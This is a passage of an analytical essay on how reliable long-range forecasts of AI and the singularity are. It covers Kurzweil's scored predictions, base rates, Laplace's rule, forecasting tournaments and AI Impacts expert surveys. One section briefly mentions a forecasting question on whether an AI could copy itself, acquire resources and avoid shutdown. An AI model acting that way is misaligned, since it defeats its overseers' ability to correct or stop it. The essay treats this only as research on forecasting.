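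Luu also disputed Karnofsky's argument that today's AI forecasts should be more accurate than the novelists' because today's forecasters weigh evidence, practise calibration and state probabilities. Luu replied that these practices help only if the probabilities come from knowledge. He pointed to a long report on when AI might transform the world, in which the chance of it happening by 2100 ranged from 34% to 88%, depending mainly on how cheap computing becomes. If that input is a guess, so is the resulting probability, despite the report's hundreds of pages.

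The arithmetic seems right to me, but a range of 34% to 88% would still be informative if anyone could defend its endpoints.

Luu found some people with better records, including Bill Gates and other Microsoft executives of the 1990s, and concluded that they succeeded because they knew their subjects in depth. Wise, however, had found that specific expertise made no difference. Wise's evidence is more systematic, since Luu picked his successful forecasters from memory and admits that this could bias the result. But Luu's insiders had private data and were often forecasting five or ten years ahead, and knowing a business well probably helps more over that period than over fifty years.

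### Is AI always twenty years away?

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. Experts and non-experts alike most often put it 15 to 25 years away. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts contradicted one another, and that their predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past predictions that had failed.

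The comparison with non-experts was a mistake. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts traces it to how Armstrong and Sotala built and read a spreadsheet, and reports that they agreed with her. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* adds that the public dataset does not divide people into experts and non-experts. The correction removes the evidence that experts predict AI no better than non-experts, but it does not show that they predict it better.

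Even after the correction, forecasters' dates differ by a century or so, so many of them must be wrong, although the spread as a whole could still be informative. Old and new predictions look much alike, apart from the very oldest. AI Impacts treats this as weak evidence that forecasters pay little attention to what has happened in the meantime.

Claims about the twenty-year habit need more caution, because people who publish a date for AI are not typical of people who have an opinion about it. The database seems to count AI researcher Donald Michie's 1970s survey of computer scientists as a single prediction. That survey covered about ten times as many people as the known public predictions of the time, and most of them correctly thought human-level AI would not arrive by 2014. Counting each respondent separately would make early AI researchers look much less rash.

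Even if people in every decade habitually say "twenty years", the latest forecast could still be right. Those who say it twenty years before the event will be correct, but nobody will be able to tell them apart from the rest at the time.

### Kurzweil's report cards

Kurzweil is unusual in having made many predictions for dates that have now passed. He claims a success rate of 86%. Stuart Armstrong, who co-authored the AI collection, organised volunteers to grade the predictions for 2009 and 2019 in Kurzweil's 1999 book. Luu graded a list of Kurzweil's predictions from Wikipedia.

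| Grader | Predictions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147, various dates | 115 correct and 12 "essentially correct" (86%) |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 172 for 2009 | About as many true or weakly true as false or weakly false |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 105 for 2019 | 12% of ratings "true", 52% "false" |
| Luu | 59, various dates | 4 correct (7%) |

The volunteers' figures are rough. Only Armstrong rated all the predictions for 2009, and most of the others rated fewer than half. For 2019, raters chose which predictions to rate, so adding up all their votes gives more weight to the predictions that more people rated. Luu instead averaged the votes on each prediction, and only 3 of the 105 came out as "true". He presents this as a correction to an overgenerous 12%. But averaging also lowers the share rated "false", from 52% of votes to 30% of predictions (32 of 105), because disagreement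 among raters pulls the average towards the middle. By either method, far more predictions failed than succeeded.

One disputed prediction is the telephone that translates between speakers of different languages, which the Wikipedia list dated to the early 2000s. Luu marked it wrong and added that even in 2022 the technology could do little more than help a tourist get around. A generous grader could point out that phones and earphones now translate live conversation. Kurzweil correctly described a product that people would want and engineers could build, but he got the date wrong by many years. Someone deciding which research to fund might forgive that error, but someone deciding whether to believe his forecast of a singularity in 2045 can't, because they are judging the date itself.

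Kurzweil has also pushed back some of his dates. In 2001 he expected that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year. By 2016, fifteen years later, he had postponed this by eighteen years, to 2029. According to Luu, the predictions that came true were mostly unexciting ones that did not depend on accelerating returns, such as widespread use of cochlear implants.

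Kurzweil has kept to 2029 as his date for human-level AI. In 2002 Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, bet him that no machine would pass the Turing test by then, with $20,000 going to the winner's chosen charity. In the test, judges hold typed conversations with a machine and with people, and try to tell which is which. The two men agreed on demanding rules, under which three judges spend two hours with each candidate and the machine must fool at least two of them.

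The bet appears to be still open in October 2026, and no machine is known to have taken the test under those rules. Chatbots have passed easier versions. In a 2025 experiment at the University of California, San Diego, people took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time after five-minute conversations. Two hours with a determined judge would be harder, but Kapor's side of the bet looks much weaker than it did in 2002. If Kurzweil wins, he will have made one very good forecast nearly thirty years ahead, which would deserve more credit than his forecast about cochlear implants.

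### Denials that failed

Believers in the singularity also cite failed forecasts, in which eminent scientists said that something could not be done. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and soon thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The first reactor ran in Chicago in December 1942, nine years after the speech.

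Clarke devoted part of *Profiles of the Future* (1962) to mistakes of this kind, which he called failures of imagination. Rutherford knew the existing evidence better than almost anyone, and by the methods he knew, splitting atoms did use more energy than it yielded. But nobody discovered uranium fission until the end of 1938. An expert can therefore be right that no known method will achieve a goal and still be wrong to call the goal impossible. This is a good reason to distrust claims that something will "never" happen, including those made by singularity sceptics.

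To find out how often scientists' confident denials fail, we would need to know how many they made, so a collection of failed denials is not a reason to think that sceptics are usually wrong. If scientists made a thousand such denials and ten proved false, the failure rate would be 1%, but those ten could still fill a chapter. Nobody publishes collections of correct denials, and anyone who scoffed at human hibernation in 1967 has been forgotten. Similarly, collections of absurd predictions about flying cars and robot servants don't show how often predictions of new technology fail. Muehlhauser found that most arguments about long-range forecasting use anecdotes like these, with each side listing the cases that suit it.

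In Wise's sample of forecasts from 1890 to 1940, people who predicted no change were not significantly more or less accurate than people who predicted change. This is only one sample, from a period of rapid invention, but it is better evidence than single cases such as Rutherford or the flying car, and it favours neither sceptics nor enthusiasts.

### What a forecast of twenty years deserves

Studies of forecasts looking twenty years or more ahead used different standards, and most of the forecasts they scored were about ordinary devices. No single success rate therefore applies to all long-range forecasts. A few patterns recur across the studies, but they affect parts of a singularity forecast differently.

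The computing part of singularity forecasts deserves the most trust. Albright, like Kott and Perconti, found that forecasters did best on information technology, probably because they could extend steady trends. That record supported Kurzweil's 2005 prediction that computing would be vastly cheaper in twenty years. But a trend can hold for decades and then break, as von Foerster's population curve did.

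The exact year in a long-range forecast deserves very little confidence. Fye and colleagues found that, even with a generous margin, only about one long-range forecast in seven came true near its date, and there is no reason to expect better beyond twenty years. It is safer to read a forecast of 2045 as meaning "some time this century, if at all".

Stated confidence also needs a large discount. Kahn and Wiener were almost certain of their forecasts, but fewer than half were right. If a forecaster with no scored record claims 90% confidence, a reader might reasonably start nearer to 50%, and lower if the forecast has several parts that must all come true. Singularity forecasts have at least three parts: the machines will arrive, they will improve themselves quickly, and society will change beyond recognition as a result. The last is a prediction about effects, the kind Wise found least reliable.

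It is less clear whether bold forecasts deserve an extra penalty. Heinlein got only one of his 17 difficult predictions right, and Kurzweil's successes were mostly tame, but Asimov and Clarke did slightly better on their difficult predictions than on the rest. Of the 389 predictions by Heinlein, Asimov and Clarke that Arb could mark right or wrong, only 18 were technical, difficult and clearly dated, which makes them the closest match to a singularity forecast. Eleven came true, but 18 predictions are too few to establish a reliable success rate, and none of them concerned an event that would make later forecasts impossible.

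## How do forecasters judge a claim that has no track record?

Nobody has a long record of scored forecasts about events like the singularity, so forecasters estimate its chances in other ways. They compare it with past events, count how long people have been trying to build the necessary machines, break the claim into steps, or look for something due soon that believers and sceptics predict differently. They use the same methods for elections and wars, but there they soon learn from the results if they chose a bad method, while a bad choice for a 2045 forecast can go unnoticed for decades.

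### What counts as a similar case

A base rate depends on which past cases a forecaster counts as similar. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) quotes Tetlock's example of Greece's possible exit from the eurozone in 2015. No country had ever left, but a forecaster could still compare it with failed negotiations, countries that withdrew from international agreements, or forced changes of currency.

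The table applies four such comparisons to the claim that a singularity will happen by 2045.

| Comparison | Record | Chance by 2045 if the record holds |
|---|---|---|
| Changes as large as farming or industry | 2 in about 12,000 years | 0.3% |
| Singularity forecasts whose dates have passed (Good, Yudkowsky) | 0 of 2 | 0% |
| Technology forecasts for eleven or more years ahead (Fye and colleagues) | 14% came true near their date | 14% |
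| Asimov's long-range predictions | 23 of 52 | 44% |

Each of these classes is defensible but has obvious faults. Counting great changes treats every century since the Stone Age alike, although people do vastly more research now. Two expired forecasts are too few to show much. The last two classes consist mostly of predictions about ordinary devices. A narrower class would contain cases more like the one being forecast, but fewer of them, and for a singularity there are soon none left. Car insurers have an easier job because they have records of many drivers. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that a different set of past data might change an insurer's estimate by 20%.

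More data also does not help if none of it covers the situation being forecast. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal points out that a trend fitted to deaths caused by AI so far would probably imply a tiny chance of human extinction. But that trend would describe present systems, and the worry is about future ones.

Careful forecasters try several reference classes and weigh them, but the weights are a matter of judgement. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe two groups who started from different comparisons. Sceptics of AI catastrophe tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly. Those who feared a catastrophe started from the fact that more intelligent species have often driven others extinct when they arrived, as humans did to large mammals on most continents. Both observations are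 true, and a neutral reader could not decide which to start from by collecting more statistics about either.

### Seventy years without success

If an event has never happened, its base rate is zero, but a forecast of zero is too confident because everything that exists was once unprecedented. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for such cases in the eighteenth century. After n trials with s successes, the rule puts the chance that the next trial succeeds at (s + 1)/(n + 2). It follows from assuming, before the first trial, that every success rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely.

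With no successes so far, the chance of at least one in the next m trials works out at

m / (n + m + 1)

Suppose each year is a trial and the count starts in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College gave artificial intelligence its name. By 2026 there have been 70 years without AGI, so the chance in the next ten years is 10/81, or about 12%. But someone might say that serious attempts began only in 2012, when a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. That leaves 14 years without AGI and a chance of 10/25, or 40%. Starting in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, gives 67%. The rule's answer depends heavily on the start date, so anyone who wants a high estimate can start the count at the latest breakthrough.

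The rule also makes the bold assumption that the first year has a 50% chance of success. Someone using it in 1956 would have been 91% sure of AGI by 1966, and would have put the chance of seventy failures in a row at only 1 in 71.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, tries to fix this problem. He imagines a person who has been isolated since 1956 and knows only how much research and computing went into AI each year, and that nobody has built AGI. As Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains, the framework still uses a sequence of trials that each succeed or fail. But Davidson replaces Laplace's 50% chance of success on the first trial with a much lower one, which he bases on cases such as the ambitious goals of other research fields and famous mathematical conjectures.

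If f is the chance of success in the first year, the formula becomes m / (n + m + 1/f − 1). The table gives the resulting chance of AGI in the ten years after 2026.

| Chance in the first year | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 12% | 40% |
| 1 in 100 | 5.6% | 8.1% |
| 1 in 300 | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 1.0% |

If the first-year chance is low, the start date hardly matters, because a problem that looked very hard to begin with does not look much harder after a few more decades of failure. But the answer then depends mostly on f. A commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* called this approach useless, because the first trial is not clearly defined and its probability has no sensible meaning. That seems too harsh, since the number summarises how hard the problem looked at the outset, which people can at least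 argue about using examples. However, choosing those examples means choosing a reference class again.

The estimate also depends on what counts as a trial. Suppose the next ten years contain as much AI research as the previous seventy. If trials are measured by research effort, both periods contain the same number, and Laplace's rule gives about 50% for the coming decade, compared with 12% if each year is a trial. Davidson tried defining trials by calendar years, researcher-years and computing power. His central estimate for AGI by 2036 was about 8%, and other plausible choices gave between 1% and 18%.

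That range is narrower than the one Laplace's rule produced from three start dates, so the discipline helped somewhat. But Davidson's isolated person does not know what any AI system can do. The estimate is a *prior*, a starting point that other evidence should change, and quoting it in 2026 without accounting for GPT-4 and its successors would be a mistake.

### Breaking the claim into steps

Forecasters can also estimate the probability of each step a claim depends on. A forecaster might give human-level machines a 60% chance of arriving by 2045. If they arrive, she gives them a 50% chance of improving themselves quickly, and if they do that, a 50% chance of transforming society beyond recognition. Multiplying the three gives 15%. Listing the separate estimates, instead of only the 15%, lets critics see exactly where they disagree.

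The product covers only one route to a singularity. Vinge's list also included improving the brain biologically. If the other routes together have an independent 10% chance of producing a singularity by 2045, the total rises from 15% to 23.5%. Leaving out routes always makes a singularity look less likely than it is, and forecasters can't include routes nobody has thought of.

Forecasters can also easily multiply the wrong numbers. In August 2015 the American election analyst Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall, and Trump won the nomination. The calculation looks suspicious, although a single upset does not prove that 2% was wrong. A candidate who survives the early stages has shown that he is stronger than people thought, so his chances at the later ones should go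 up. If he has a 50% chance at the first stage and an 80% chance at each later stage he reaches, his overall chance is 16%.

The steps in a singularity forecast probably depend on one another. If machines matched human researchers much sooner than sceptics expected, the sceptics would have reason to doubt their estimates of how hard the next step is. Multiplying the steps' probabilities as if they were independent can therefore make the forecast look too unlikely. This risk grows with the number of steps, because ten steps at 90% each multiply to only 35%.

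Forecasters are also unsure about the probabilities themselves. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates combined uncertain estimates of the steps to a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AGI and put the risk at about 1.6%. He argued that the ordinary average is misleading when estimates differ by several powers of ten. If a forecaster thinks the risk is equally likely to be 50% or 0.5%, the ordinary average is about 25%, but the geometric mean (the square root of the two multiplied together) is 5%.

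Bates used the geometric mean. For one person's uncertainty about the world, the ordinary average is right, because half the time the risk really is 50%. The geometric mean is easier to defend for combining several people's opinions, when one of them may be wildly wrong. In the comments on *Dissolving AI Risk*, the version he posted on a forum, Bates agreed that there was a reasonable argument for simple averages too. The choice of average can change the answer fivefold, even when everybody agrees on the earlier steps.

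### Looking for an early sign

Two people who disagree about 2100 may also disagree about something that will happen by 2030, in which case they can find out sooner which of them was closer. The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that includes Tetlock and the economist Ezra Karger, has tried to find such short-term questions for the risk of AI catastrophe. A singularity is a different event, because it could turn out well, but the same disagreements about speed and control affect forecasts of both.

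In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues ran an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Eleven people worried about AI and eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and talking. They looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their minds. At the start, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 25% among the worried participants and 0.1% among the sceptics.

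A good crux has to be informative, and both outcomes have to be reasonably likely. In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, a worried participant whose estimate is 25% thinks a certain event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happened, she would lower her estimate to 6.2%, and if it didn't, she would raise it to 29.7%. The weighted average of the two has to be 25%, because anyone who expected to end up higher should raise the estimate now. The *value of information* measures how far her estimate will probably move, in either direction, once she knows whether the event happened.

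The cruxes explained little of the disagreement. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. After eight weeks of discussion, the worried group's median had fallen only to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen only to 0.12%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the attention AI risk received after the release of GPT-4.

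Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap. A better explanation is that they agreed about the things a question for 2030 can test. Both groups thought there was about a 90% chance that, by 2100, AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of the kinds of mental work that matter to the economy. But the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Short-term measures of AI's abilities are unlikely to settle a dispute about how quickly those abilities will give AI power.

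*All forecasting is conditional forecasting* suggests another reason for the weak results. People often break the same question into different parts, so a shared list of cruxes may fit neither side's reasoning. One person might focus on whether machines will develop dangerous goals, and another on whether anything could kill everyone.

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, asking each for events that would noticeably change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Each event had to have at least a 10% chance of happening, in some cases given that an earlier one had happened, so the answers formed a branching tree. The team turned the answers into 75 questions with fixed rules. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how their extinction estimate would change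 if it happened and if it didn't.

For questions due by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms, which had scored very low. The highest-rated question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and meet an ineffectual response. It was worth only 6.3% of the maximum information, and few people would call such an event an early sign. The bet between Kurzweil and Kapor on the Turing test, one of the platform questions, scored 0.27%. If a computer fooled the judges, Kurzweil would be right about the date, but these eight people would barely change their estimates of the risk of extinction.

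Eight raters is a very small sample. They also had to predict their own future reactions, and nobody can check those predictions until the questions start to resolve in 2030. The predictions may be wrong, because people who say a result would change their minds sometimes decide, once it arrives, that it was not quite the result they meant.

### Scoring an answer that comes too late

Forecasters may put little effort into a question that nobody will ever score. One solution is to appoint people to decide the answer later. *AI safety forecasting questions* (Sempere, 2023) describes a "resolution council" for questions that can't be settled any other way. McCaslin and colleagues wrote a question about whether an AGI is safely under human control, to be resolved partly by surveying experts.

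A panel could in principle decide whether Kurzweil's loosely defined Singularity had happened by 2045, but forecasters would then have to predict the panel's verdict as well as what happens. If enthusiasts are likely to dominate the panel, a forecaster who expects no singularity might sensibly answer "yes". Choosing the members in advance makes the panel harder to pack, but people chosen in 2026 may have died or changed their views by 2045. Forecasters would still have to wait until 2045 to learn the result.

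*Reciprocal scoring* gives forecasters a score straight away. The organiser recruits forecasters with good records, splits them into two groups that can't communicate, and asks both the same question. Each person earns more the closer their answer is to the other group's median. *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a post by the blogger Scott Alexander, explains why this might reward accuracy. If forecasters expect the other group to aim for the truth, their best way to match its median is to aim for the truth too.

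*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero, all repeat 100 million from a quick search, or all work hard and arrive at 500 million. In each case, none of them would gain by changing their answer alone. They will all work hard and answer honestly if they know that at least one of them always does so, and if they believe that people who do the work will reach the same number. That second belief is reasonable for next month's oil price, but much less so for a singularity, where people who have worked hard on the question for years still disagree by centuries.

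Private knowledge is another problem. If only Anna has read an important article, she will predict other people's forecasts better by ignoring it. Karger and colleagues reply that large teams usually find the same information. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. But this calculation doesn't apply to unpublished results inside an AI company, because outsiders' chances of finding them may not be independent, and everyone outside may miss them.

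Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups and asked them ten questions on topics including Covid cases, the weather and the stock market, all with answers due on 30 June. The first group competed for prizes based on the real outcomes. The second competed to match a panel of superforecasters, and the third knew that prizes would be drawn at random.

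| Group | Error in the median forecast (lower is better) | Error across the full range of forecasts (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for matching real outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Rewarded for matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| No reward for accuracy | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

The figures are each group's typical error on a scale where zero is the average of the unrewarded group. Reciprocal scoring clearly beat having no incentive. It did about as well as ordinary scoring on the first measure and slightly worse on the second. This is evidence that it improves accuracy over no scoring, but not that it beats scoring against real outcomes when those will be known. The questions all resolved within four weeks, and participants were trying to match superforecasters who were themselves competing on real outcomes. A contest about 2045 could not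 score the group being matched on real outcomes until then.

A second study shows how agreement can mislead. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters each predicted American Covid deaths and how 13 policies would change them. The teams did not talk to each other but ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Their combined median forecast for deaths in 2020 was 280,000, and the actual number was just under 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, but almost 317,000 people had died that year by the end of September. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 of 19 respondents admitted that they had sometimes reported forecasts that differed from their beliefs, though usually not by much.

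*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), which Tetlock co-wrote, proposes using forecasters' predictions of one another to judge explanations and policy options as well as probabilities. This may well make debates more careful. But Narayanan and Kapoor point out that once a tournament publishes its medians, the next group can start from those. When there is little new evidence, forecasters can converge more easily on last year's published number than on the true probability.

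### Should governments use these probabilities?

Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue that governments should ignore estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. They have no objection to such forecasts as research. Their point is that a state which restricts people's freedom, for instance by banning the open release of AI models, owes them reasons that they could reasonably accept. They can think of only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and they argue that all three fail here:

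- Induction needs a class of similar past events. They consider human extinction through AI too unlike anything in history to have one.
- Deduction needs a reliable model. Astronomers can estimate the risk from giant asteroids by extending the known frequency of small impacts, because the physics is the same. There is no comparable theory of technological progress and government. Estimates based on how much computing a brain does rest on much weaker assumptions, and leave out whether people would lose control of the machines.
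- Subjective judgement is what remains, and in their view it only spares forecasters from explaining themselves. Experts' numbers differ by factors of a hundred or more.

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that a good record on other questions can't easily show whose estimates of small risks to trust. One forecaster gives the true probability of every event. Another does the same but never goes below 1%, so he exaggerates every risk smaller than that. If the events' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the two forecasts differ on only about one question in a hundred. When an event with almost no chance doesn't happen, a forecast of 1% worsens his Brier score on that question by only 0.0001. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a trillion questions to tell the two forecasters apart reliably.

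That is a good criticism of overall scores, but we might still detect the exaggeration by looking only at rare events. If a forecaster correctly gives 300 unrelated events a 1% chance each, there is a 95% chance that at least one will happen. If none does, he has probably been exaggerating. The harder problem is that skill at forecasting floods or plane crashes may not carry over to AI, which again raises the question of what counts as similar. The argument about tiny risks also barely applies to someone who, like Chalmers, thinks human-level AI is more likely than not this century.

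The main reply is that governments can't avoid probabilities. Suppose a safety rule would cost $10 billion and halve the chance of a $10 trillion disaster. On cost alone, the rule is worth having if the chance of the disaster is above 0.2%. A minister who rejects the rule as too expensive is acting as if the chance is below 0.2%, even if she has never written down a number. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger similarly says that congressional hearings on AI rest on the belief that the risk is large enough to matter, but that people rarely state this belief. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a response to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, adds that explicit probabilities let people see who has predicted AI progress accurately.

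Narayanan and Kapoor rely on some unstated probabilities themselves. They write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, and a reader asked in the comments how they could know that if forecasts are so unreliable. They also describe a 15% chance of doom as about a thousand times too high to call techno-optimistic, which would put their limit for the label near 0.015%. That limit is not an estimate of the risk, but it is surprisingly definite for people who distrust putting probabilities on doom.

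The reply shows that decisions imply probabilities, but not that the published ones are any good. A decision usually implies only that the chance is above or below some level. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and nobody needs an exact figure to support those. The same reader pointed out that the policies should also be good enough if the risk is high. If a cheap policy meets both conditions, people can adopt it without first agreeing on the probability. They do have to address the probability for the policies they fight over, which are costly and make sense only if the risk is large.

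An official choosing a policy needs to know how much a particular measure would change the probability of disaster, not just the probability itself. Karger and colleagues use mask mandates to show how easily forecasts of such effects go wrong. A forecaster may expect more deaths in a world with a mandate, because governments impose mandates when many people are dying, and still believe that masks save lives. An AI forecast could mislead in the same way if governments impose strict rules only after frightening accidents. Karger and colleagues therefore asked forecasters to assume that each policy took effect immediately and that nothing else changed.

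Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes replacing the single probability with separate measures of evidence and ignorance. In his example, you have seen three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six faces has a star, so your *Belief* in rolling a star is 1/6. Up to four faces could have stars, so the *Plausibility* is 4/6. Someone who had to give a single probability might say 1/3, the share of stars among the faces seen, but nobody could tell how much of that was a guess.

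Two experts who both put the risk of AI catastrophe at 25% could mean different things. One might have strong evidence on both sides, with a Belief and a Plausibility of 25%. The other might know almost nothing, with a Belief of 0.1% and a Plausibility of 99.7%. Lohn is right that a government should want to know which expert it is listening to, and it should probably spend more on investigating the risk if it is the second. But experts would still have to judge the strength of their own evidence, and an official who must vote this year would still have to decide how seriously to take a danger with a Plausibility of 99.7% and almost no evidence behind it.

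## What do expert surveys, tournaments and prediction platforms show?

Instead of using reference classes, a forecaster can look up when other people expect human-level AI. AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. The Forecasting Research Institute questions a panel of experts and superforecasters, and anyone with an account can enter a forecast on the website Metaculus. The latest even-odds dates from these three sources range from 2028 to 2098. Nearly all are for human-level AI, which is only the first part of a singularity forecast.

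### Four surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts emails people who have recently published at leading AI conferences and asks when various milestones will become feasible. The most quoted milestone is "high-level machine intelligence", which is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Some respondents are asked about occupations instead, and they give much later dates. Katja Grace, who has led all four surveys, complains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the method.

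The table gives the year in which the researchers' combined forecast reaches 50%.

| Answers collected | Researchers | Response rate | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The last row comes from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results that AI Impacts published in September 2026. (Portfolio gives 2059 for the 2022 survey, as AI Impacts first did, but a later paper implies 2060.)

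In 2016 the researchers expected machines to be able to do every task in 45 years, but by the end of 2024 they expected it in 18. The biggest change came between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included ChatGPT's release. Changes in the questions' wording cannot explain it, because AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) kept almost all the earlier questions. The broader sample might explain a little, since AI Impacts invited authors from six venues that year instead of two.

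All three revisions made the date earlier. Forecasters who use their evidence well should revise in both directions. Three revisions are too few to establish a pattern, but they fit the idea that researchers have been slow to react. The newest answers were also more than eighteen months old when they were published.

The researchers' combined forecast can be 2042 even if none of them named that year. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts fit a curve to each person's three points and then combine the curves, and both steps involve judgement. Suppose one researcher gives an 80% chance of the event by 2042 and another gives 20%. The average is 50%, so their combined forecast is 2042, although one expects the event earlier and the other later.

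The choice of fitted curve matters most for sceptics' forecasts. If someone gives a 1% chance within ten years, 2% within twenty and 5% within forty, the analyst has to extrapolate to estimate when the chance will reach 50%, and another reasonable curve could move that date by decades.

### Every task or every occupation

An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could also do every job. The forecast date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 104 years later in the 2022 survey and is 56 years later in the latest one.

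AI Impacts assigned the two questions at random, so the gap is not due to differences between the groups who answered them. Portfolio reports that the survey researchers are unsure of the cause. The order of the questions may be one explanation. Before the general question, people asked about occupations consider particular jobs, including truck driver and surgeon, and name one that machines will be among the last to take over, so they answer with a hard case in mind. People asked about "every task" may be thinking of office work and overlooking manual work such as plumbing.

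*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, reports the gap but describes high-level machine intelligence as able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That definition comes from an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, and it would make the gap unremarkable, because doing most jobs at a typical level is much easier than doing all of them better than people. The two dates do contradict each other under the definition AI Impacts used. Someone who quotes 2042 as the experts' date for human-level AI is therefore choosing the earlier of two answers from the same population.

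Other differences are also hard to explain by evidence about AI. Respondents give later dates when AI Impacts asks how likely a milestone is by a given year than when it asks in what year the milestone will reach a given probability. In 2016, researchers from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in about 30 years and those from North America in about 74, while highly cited researchers gave roughly the same dates as everyone else.

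### What researchers think of an intelligence explosion

AI Impacts has also asked respondents how likely an argument close to Good's is to be broadly correct. The argument is that if AI systems did nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. In 2023 about 53% chose "about even chance" or higher, and about 29% chose "likely" or "quite likely". The 2016 figures were about 50% and 29%.

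Over seven years, the researchers moved their forecast for the machines' arrival 14 years earlier, but hardly changed their views on what the machines would do next. That counts against the idea that they had just become more enthusiastic about AI in general. The result probably overstates support for an intelligence explosion, though, because respondents saw the argument without the objections to it, and some may have meant only that it sounded reasonable.

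Experts are more confident about slower change. In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the median respondent gave a 60% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within thirty years of high-level machine intelligence, and the median chance of a dramatic increase in the pace of technological progress over the same period was 80%. This timescale is close to Chalmers's version of the singularity, which allows decades for each step, and much longer than Bostrom's eighteen months.

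### The researchers who did not answer

For the latest survey, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and got 2,052 replies. The organisation can check whether respondents resemble non-respondents in visible ways, such as where they work, but not whether they hold the same opinions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that the 2023 survey may have been biased towards alarm.

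Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, estimated how much this bias could matter in a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024). About 40% of respondents had put the chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome at 10% or more. If worried researchers were three times as likely to reply as the rest, the true share would be about 20%. Similarly, if half of those who reply expect human-level AI before 2042, and they are twice as likely to reply as the rest, then only a third of the field expects it before 2042.

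The choice of sample could also bias the forecast towards a later date. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because their employers publish less and less at the venues AI Impacts draws on. Field and colleagues found these researchers less sceptical of explosive growth than academics, so a survey that reached more of them might well give an earlier date than 2042.

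A much smaller poll had very different results. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report, the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in October 2026. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, including some it was not trained for. Of the respondents, 22% said AGI already existed, another 24% expected it within two years, and 26% said AI already improved itself with little human help. About a hundred self-selected people cannot represent the field, but the definition alone would explain much of the difference from the 2042 estimate. A researcher could believe that machines already match people across a wide range of intellectual tasks and still expect it to be decades before they can do every task.

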